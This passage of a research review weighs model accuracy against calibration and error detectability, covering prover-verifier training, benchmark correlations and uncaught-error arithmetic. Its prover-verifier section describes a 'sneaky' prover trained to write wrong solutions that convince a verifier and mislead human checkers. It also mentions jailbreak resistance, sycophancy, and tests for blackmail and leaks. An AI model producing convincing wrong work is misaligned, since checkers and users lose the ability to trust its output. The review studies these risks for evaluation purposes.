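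Scoring confidence lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. On the other tests, accuracy was 2.3 points higher in one case and 1.6 lower in the other. On HotpotQA, the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence than the low ECE that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because giving every answer 62% confidence would produce an equally low ECE. A randomly chosen wrong answer would still receive higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one almost a third of the time.

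Asking the accuracy-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the change in reward mattered far more than the prompt. The method that worked best on mathematics first showed the model 500 written analyses of uncertainty. It raised AUROC to 0.78, with an accuracy of 72.2%, but on the five other tests accuracy fell to 43.8%, 8.7 points below the accuracy-only model and 4.0 below the untrained one.

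Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge the accuracy-only model's solutions. In mathematics, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.47 for the accuracy-only model's stated confidence. The wrong solutions therefore differed from the right ones in ways that another model could learn to recognise, even though the accuracy-only model's own confidence did not distinguish them.

Other results are mixed on whether training for calibration lowers accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods of this kind improved Qwen3-8B's calibration but lowered its accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), which uses a model's own confidence to rank its answers for training, reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026), which scores the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning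 as well as at the end, aims only to avoid a "substantial" loss of accuracy.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Training can also reward solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that training a model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to evaluate under time pressure. To address this, they used a training game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier.

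In each round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then plays one of two roles at random. The helpful role rewards it for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role rewards it for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution in the next round, so it gradually learns to reject deceptive solutions, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the improved verifier will accept.

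People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, although the prover had trained only against a small model. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions and tended to miss its errors. Because the same game produces both provers, a developer has to make sure that only the helpful one reaches users.

The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the earlier prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the correctness-only model. They suspected that the tax came from requiring one model to both find the answer and explain it clearly, so they separated the two tasks. They train a solver only for accuracy. A translator then rewrites the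 solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, and is penalized if it changes the answer.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier, on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |

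The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The ordinary game may be an unfairly weak comparison because its prover had to write the proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain part of its low score.

We don't yet know whether the translated solutions make errors easier to catch. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured, but didn't test them on people. They also don't report how many of the solver's wrong answers the verifier rejected. This matters because the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems and the translator kept those answers. A tidier version of a wrong solution could make the mistake easier or harder to see. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations in a clearer style, readers became worse at spotting some errors.

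### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

Declining to answer conflicts with accuracy as benchmarks define it, because every refusal gives up some chance of a point, however small. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid made-up answers altogether by using a fixed database and a calculator and declining everything else, but it would score badly on any broad benchmark. Penalizing wrong answers removes this conflict without changing the model's abilities.

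Reporting confidence honestly doesn't conflict with accuracy in this way. A model can give its best guess to every question and still attach low confidence to the doubtful ones. Damani and colleagues showed that training can bring a real model closer to this with little loss of accuracy on the task it was trained on. So the overconfidence that follows accuracy-only training comes largely from the reward. The methods are still imperfect, since they reduced accuracy on other tasks, but those losses don't show that an accurate model has to be overconfident.

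The evidence is weaker for written solutions. The loss of accuracy seems to come mostly from making one model do two jobs, but none of these studies shows that separating the jobs helps people catch errors. Accuracy training also doesn't always make errors harder to catch. For the two models that Zhu and colleagues followed, readers' ability to spot errors stayed roughly the same throughout training.

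Better rewards also can't reveal an error that nothing in the model or its solution distinguishes from a right answer. If a model has learned a false fact as firmly as a true one, it will give both the same confidence, and a clear explanation will make both look equally sound. It is still unclear how many of a strong model's errors are like this, because the training experiments here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, except for Kirchner and colleagues' work with models from the GPT-4 family. To find out, researchers would need to train a large model with and without these rewards, then use one fixed checker to judge the errors that both versions make on the same questions.

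## Is the more accurate model still the safer choice once checking is counted?

Most users can't retrain a model, so they choose between finished ones, often knowing little more than their benchmark scores. For them, the safer model is the one that leaves fewer or less harmful errors in the work after someone has checked it.

### The case for choosing by accuracy

A more accurate model gives the checker fewer errors to catch. In 1,000 answers, a model that is wrong 5% of the time makes 50 errors, and one that is wrong 20% of the time makes 200. If a checker caught none of the first model's errors, it would have to catch three quarters of the second model's for both to end up with 50 uncaught errors.

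Accurate models also tend to be better checkers. Zhou and colleagues found this when models judged each other's solutions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found something similar on R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU's exam questions had a correlation of +0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but only +0.16 with the share of safe records that a model labeled safe. The more knowledgeable models were therefore mainly better at spotting unsafe records.

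Many safety scores also rise with general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most between models. That single number captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared it with scores on safety benchmarks, arranged so that higher always means safer. These are some of the correlations:

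| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that a language model rates highly | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
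| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability. They warn that a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. For a user, the same correlations are reassuring, because the more capable model will usually do better on those benchmarks. The researchers partly agree, and advise safety researchers to spend less time on problems that general progress will probably solve.

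The positive correlations, however, are weak evidence about whether errors can be caught. TruthfulQA's score is itself a measure of accuracy, so we would expect it to correlate with accuracy on other tests. The biosecurity result is also almost true by definition, since every right answer counts against the model. The sycophancy result is more relevant, and there the less capable models did better. Hussain and Nielbo later found that more accurate models were better at keeping right answers under pressure, so the more capable models' disadvantage may depend on the models or the test.

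### Two calibration scores, two conclusions

Ren and colleagues also compared accuracy with calibration on MMLU. More accurate chat models almost always had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.955, but the correlation between accuracy and RMS calibration error was only 0.20. Across 44 image-recognition models, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.15.

They explain the difference by splitting the Brier score in two. If a_c is the accuracy of the n_c answers that have confidence c, then

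$$\text{Brier}=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}(a_c-c)^2+\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,a_c(1-a_c)$$

The first sum is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, which the researchers call the refinement term, approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so an accurate model gets a good Brier score even if its calibration is ordinary. They conclude that the Brier score is misleading for comparing models and recommend RMS calibration error instead.

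Dropping the refinement term also removes information about discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The hypothetical models X and Y from the start were both 80% accurate, but the term is zero for X, whose right and wrong answers have different confidence values, and 0.16 for Y, which has the same confidence in every answer. An evaluator who drops the term would need to publish AUROC as well to capture this difference.

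### Later tests of safety and capability

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models and analysed 48 benchmarks of capability and safety. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with each other. For example, in one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model could get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias.

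Other safety measures have a weaker link with capability. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA scores into a single knowledge score, which had a correlation of +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with refusing harmful requests that used jailbreaks. When they roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and +0.34. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's ranking in public votes and its safety score, which reflects its tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity.

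Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can produce a misleading correlation. Two of their safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Several correlations in the earlier sections are based on seven or fewer models.

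None of these safety benchmarks measures how many of a model's wrong answers a checker misses. A user has to calculate that from the model's error rate and the checker's detection rate.

### How many errors get through?

If a model is wrong on a share e of questions and the checker has a detection rate D, then

$$\text{uncaught error rate}=e\,(1-D)$$

Zhou and colleagues found that one verifier caught 68% of a weaker model's errors on mathematics and 17% of a stronger model's. Suppose, using invented error rates, that the weaker model is wrong on 20% of questions and the stronger one on 10%. The weaker model's uncaught error rate is then 0.20 × 0.32 = 6.4%, and the stronger model's is 0.10 × 0.83 = 8.3%. The stronger model makes half as many errors but leaves about 30% more uncaught. At these detection rates, it would leave fewer errors uncaught than the weaker model only if its error rate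 were below 7.7% (0.064 / 0.83 ≈ 0.077).

The example shows that the ranking can reverse, but not that it usually does, because both detection rates come from the same set of problems and could be different in ordinary use.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues on explanations allows a more realistic estimate, because it gives accuracy and detection for the same models on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Error rate | Detection rate | Uncaught error rate | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
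|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 68% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 | 4.1% | 17% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, OLMo2-7B | 71.4% | 75% | 17.9% | 50.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 20.6% | 28% | 14.8% | 16.3% |

After checking, the more accurate model still has fewer uncaught errors on both benchmarks, but its lead is smaller. On MMLU-Pro, OLMo2-7B makes 3.5 times as many errors as DeepSeek-V3, but only 1.2 times as many go uncaught. These estimates are rough because each detection rate weights two groups of wrong answers equally, though the groups may differ in size. In Zhou and colleagues' filtering test with two Gemma2 models, the larger one also stayed ahead.

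### What happens to the answers the checker rejects?

The uncaught error rate ignores right answers that the checker rejects. If the checker accepts 90% of right answers from either model in the invented example, 1,000 answers from each divide as follows:

| Outcome | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 720 | 810 |
| Right but rejected | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong and rejected | 136 | 17 |
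| Wrong but accepted | 64 | 83 |

Someone who sees only accepted answers needs to know what share of them is wrong. With an acceptance rate A, it is

$$\frac{e(1-D)}{e(1-D)+(1-e)A}$$

The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then 64 / 784, or 8.2%, for the weaker model and 83 / 893, or 9.3%, for the stronger. The gap is smaller than before because the stronger model also gives more right answers. Zhou and colleagues found that acceptance rates approached 100% for the strongest generators. If the checker accepted all of the stronger model's right answers but only 80% of the weaker model's, the stronger model would have the lower share, 8.4% against 9.1%.

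The share of accepted answers that are right also estimates the accuracy of a system that discards each rejected answer and tries again. Lu and colleagues subtract the solver's original accuracy from this share and call the result verifier gain. In the example with 90% acceptance, the gain is almost 12 points for the weaker model and less than one for the stronger. In their tests of 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

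Retrying helps only if the model can solve the problem. If the weaker model fails the same 200 problems every time, each retry is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer. With enough retries, the checker could accept wrong answers to all 200, and the system would be no more accurate than the model alone. The more accurate model would then be the better choice, even though its errors are convincing.

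A person can instead review the rejected answers and correct them. This would take 216 reviews for the weaker model and 107 for the stronger. The weaker model would require 109 more reviews but leave 19 fewer uncaught errors, or about six extra reviews per error avoided. The extra reviews are worthwhile if avoiding an error matters more than the time spent on about six reviews, as it might for a medical record but probably wouldn't for a draft email.

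A user of the stronger model could also use those 109 extra reviews on answers that the checker had accepted. Reviewing accepted answers at random would find about ten errors and leave 73, more than the weaker model's 64. To match the weaker model, the reviews would have to find 19 errors, nearly twice as many. They could do so if the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

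These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. If they aren't, the total harm is

$$\sum_k e_k(1-D_k)\,h_k$$

where h_k is the harm from an error of type k. Suppose a serious error does ten times as much harm as a minor one. If 16 of the weaker model's 64 uncaught errors and eight of the stronger model's 83 are serious, their totals are 208 and 155, so the stronger model does less harm despite leaving more errors. Different numbers could just as easily favour the weaker model. The experiments with verifiers counted every error equally, so they can't show which is more common.

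### When accuracy settles the choice

If errors are equally harmful, the stronger model leaves fewer uncaught errors when

$$\frac{e_{\text{strong}}}{e_{\text{weak}}}<\frac{1-D_{\text{weak}}}{1-D_{\text{strong}}}$$

For a weaker model that is wrong 20% of the time, the condition gives these limits:

| Detection rate, weaker model | Detection rate, stronger model | Stronger model is ahead if its error rate is below |
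|---|---|---|
| 68% | 68% | 20.0% |
| 60% | 50% | 16.0% |
| 95% | 85% | 6.7% |
| 68% | 17% | 7.7% |
| 68% | 0% | 6.4% |

The more accurate model is the safer choice when nobody checks the answers, or when the checker catches the same share of both models' errors. It is also safer when it makes fewer errors in total than the checker misses from the less accurate one. In the last row, the more accurate model is safer at any error rate below 6.4%, even if the checker misses all its errors.

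The detection rate matters most when the models are close in accuracy or the checker is very good. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 9%, catching 50% of the first model's errors but only 44% of the second's cancels the second model's advantage. A drop in detection from 95% to 85% triples the share of errors that get through, while a drop from 60% to 50% increases it by only a quarter.

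### Does trustworthiness come down to accuracy?

Some of the disagreement about accuracy concerns what people should want from a model. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that a trustworthy answer needs sound reasons or evidence as well as a high chance of being right. They also argue that users should be able to trace the reasoning or see how uncertain the model is, and should trust the answer no more than it deserves. *Beyond Accuracy*, their paper, accepts that higher accuracy somewhat reduces made-up answers, but objects to regulators and developers treating it as the main measure of reliability.

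Li and colleagues also describe an "accuracy paradox", in which users of a more accurate model assume that each answer is reliable and check less, so the remaining errors do more damage. A more accurate model can leave more errors uncaught if users check much less. Suppose a user checks 80% of the answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time and catches every error in the answers they check. Their uncaught error rate is 2%. If they switch to a model that is wrong 4% of the time and stop checking, the uncaught error rate doubles to 4%. But if they had checked only half of the first model's answers, the rate would fall from 5% to 4%. Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how much less people check, so they give no estimate of how often the paradox occurs.

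One reply is that a user may care only about final outcomes. Someone who asks when a train leaves doesn't need the reasoning behind the answer, and should prefer the model that gives the right time more often, even if it can't explain how it found it. This is a good objection to demanding explanations for their own sake.

Yet caring only about outcomes doesn't make accuracy sufficient. The final outcome depends on which errors get through, and that depends on detection as well as accuracy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, treat accepting an answer, verifying it or abstaining as a choice that should minimise expected loss. In a simple case, a check costs k and always catches an error, an uncaught error costs h, and the answer has a probability p of being right. Checking pays if

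$$(1-p)\,h>k$$

If a check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $50, the user should check every answer that has less than a 96% chance of being right. Accuracy gives only the average chance, so to decide which answers to check, the user needs calibrated confidence figures that differ between answers.

Knowing how a model fails can also improve later outcomes. Cai and colleagues point out that drawing more answers from a model reduces random errors but not a systematic error that the answers share. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore need different remedies.

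The argument for choosing the more accurate model is weakest where someone has to justify a decision. A court or a benefits office owes reasons to the people it rules on, and a model that is usually right but gives no grounds that anyone can examine doesn't supply them. In those settings, trustworthiness includes providing such reasons, which even a perfect count of errors wouldn't measure.

### What model reports leave out

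Developers rarely publish the figures that these choices require. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. None of the nine includes calibration results, though all cover dozens of benchmarks. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration. The researchers describe their survey as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

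One proposal is to report a calibration score with every benchmark result and add a column for it to major leaderboards. Peer reviewers would treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, much like leaving out basic training settings. Calculating the score requires only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong judgement for each answer, and most current benchmarks can already provide both.

A leaderboard should show AUROC beside expected calibration error (ECE), because a model can score well on ECE while giving every answer the same confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores the actual confidence values, but a reviewer deciding which answers to check first only needs them ranked by confidence.

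### What evaluators could publish

An evaluator who already has a model's answers and an answer key could add several figures at little cost:

| What to publish | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Separate counts of wrong answers and refusals | A new count of existing results |
| Calibration error and AUROC, beside the scores of a model with constant confidence | A confidence figure for each answer |
| Accuracy after a reviewer corrects the least confident fifth | The same confidence figures |
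| The full answer and result for every question | Permission to release the test questions |
| Detection and acceptance rates for one named checker | One more model call per answer |

The last row would let users calculate the uncaught error rate directly. The evaluator would have to use the same checker version and instructions for every model, or the rates would not be comparable. Asking a model for its confidence can also change its answers, so the evaluator should publish the exact prompt.

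Results for individual questions would let other researchers compare models on the problems they all failed and remove questions with wrong answer keys. Desai and colleagues released such data for their 53 models. Collecting it took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. Other researchers can now run a new benchmark on some of those models and compare the results with the existing ones. But if the questions are released, later models may be trained on them.

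Other figures need new data. Measuring how many errors people catch requires readers with the right expertise, and weighting errors by harm requires someone to judge the consequences of each one. For the most accurate models, experts would first have to check the answer key, because mistakes in the key can cause much of what looks like undetected error.

Open-ended writing is even harder to evaluate, because a question can have many acceptable answers. Researchers haven't agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for such text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest grouping responses by meaning as a starting point for measuring confidence, but they argue that this work should not delay reporting on multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and programming tests, where existing measures apply.
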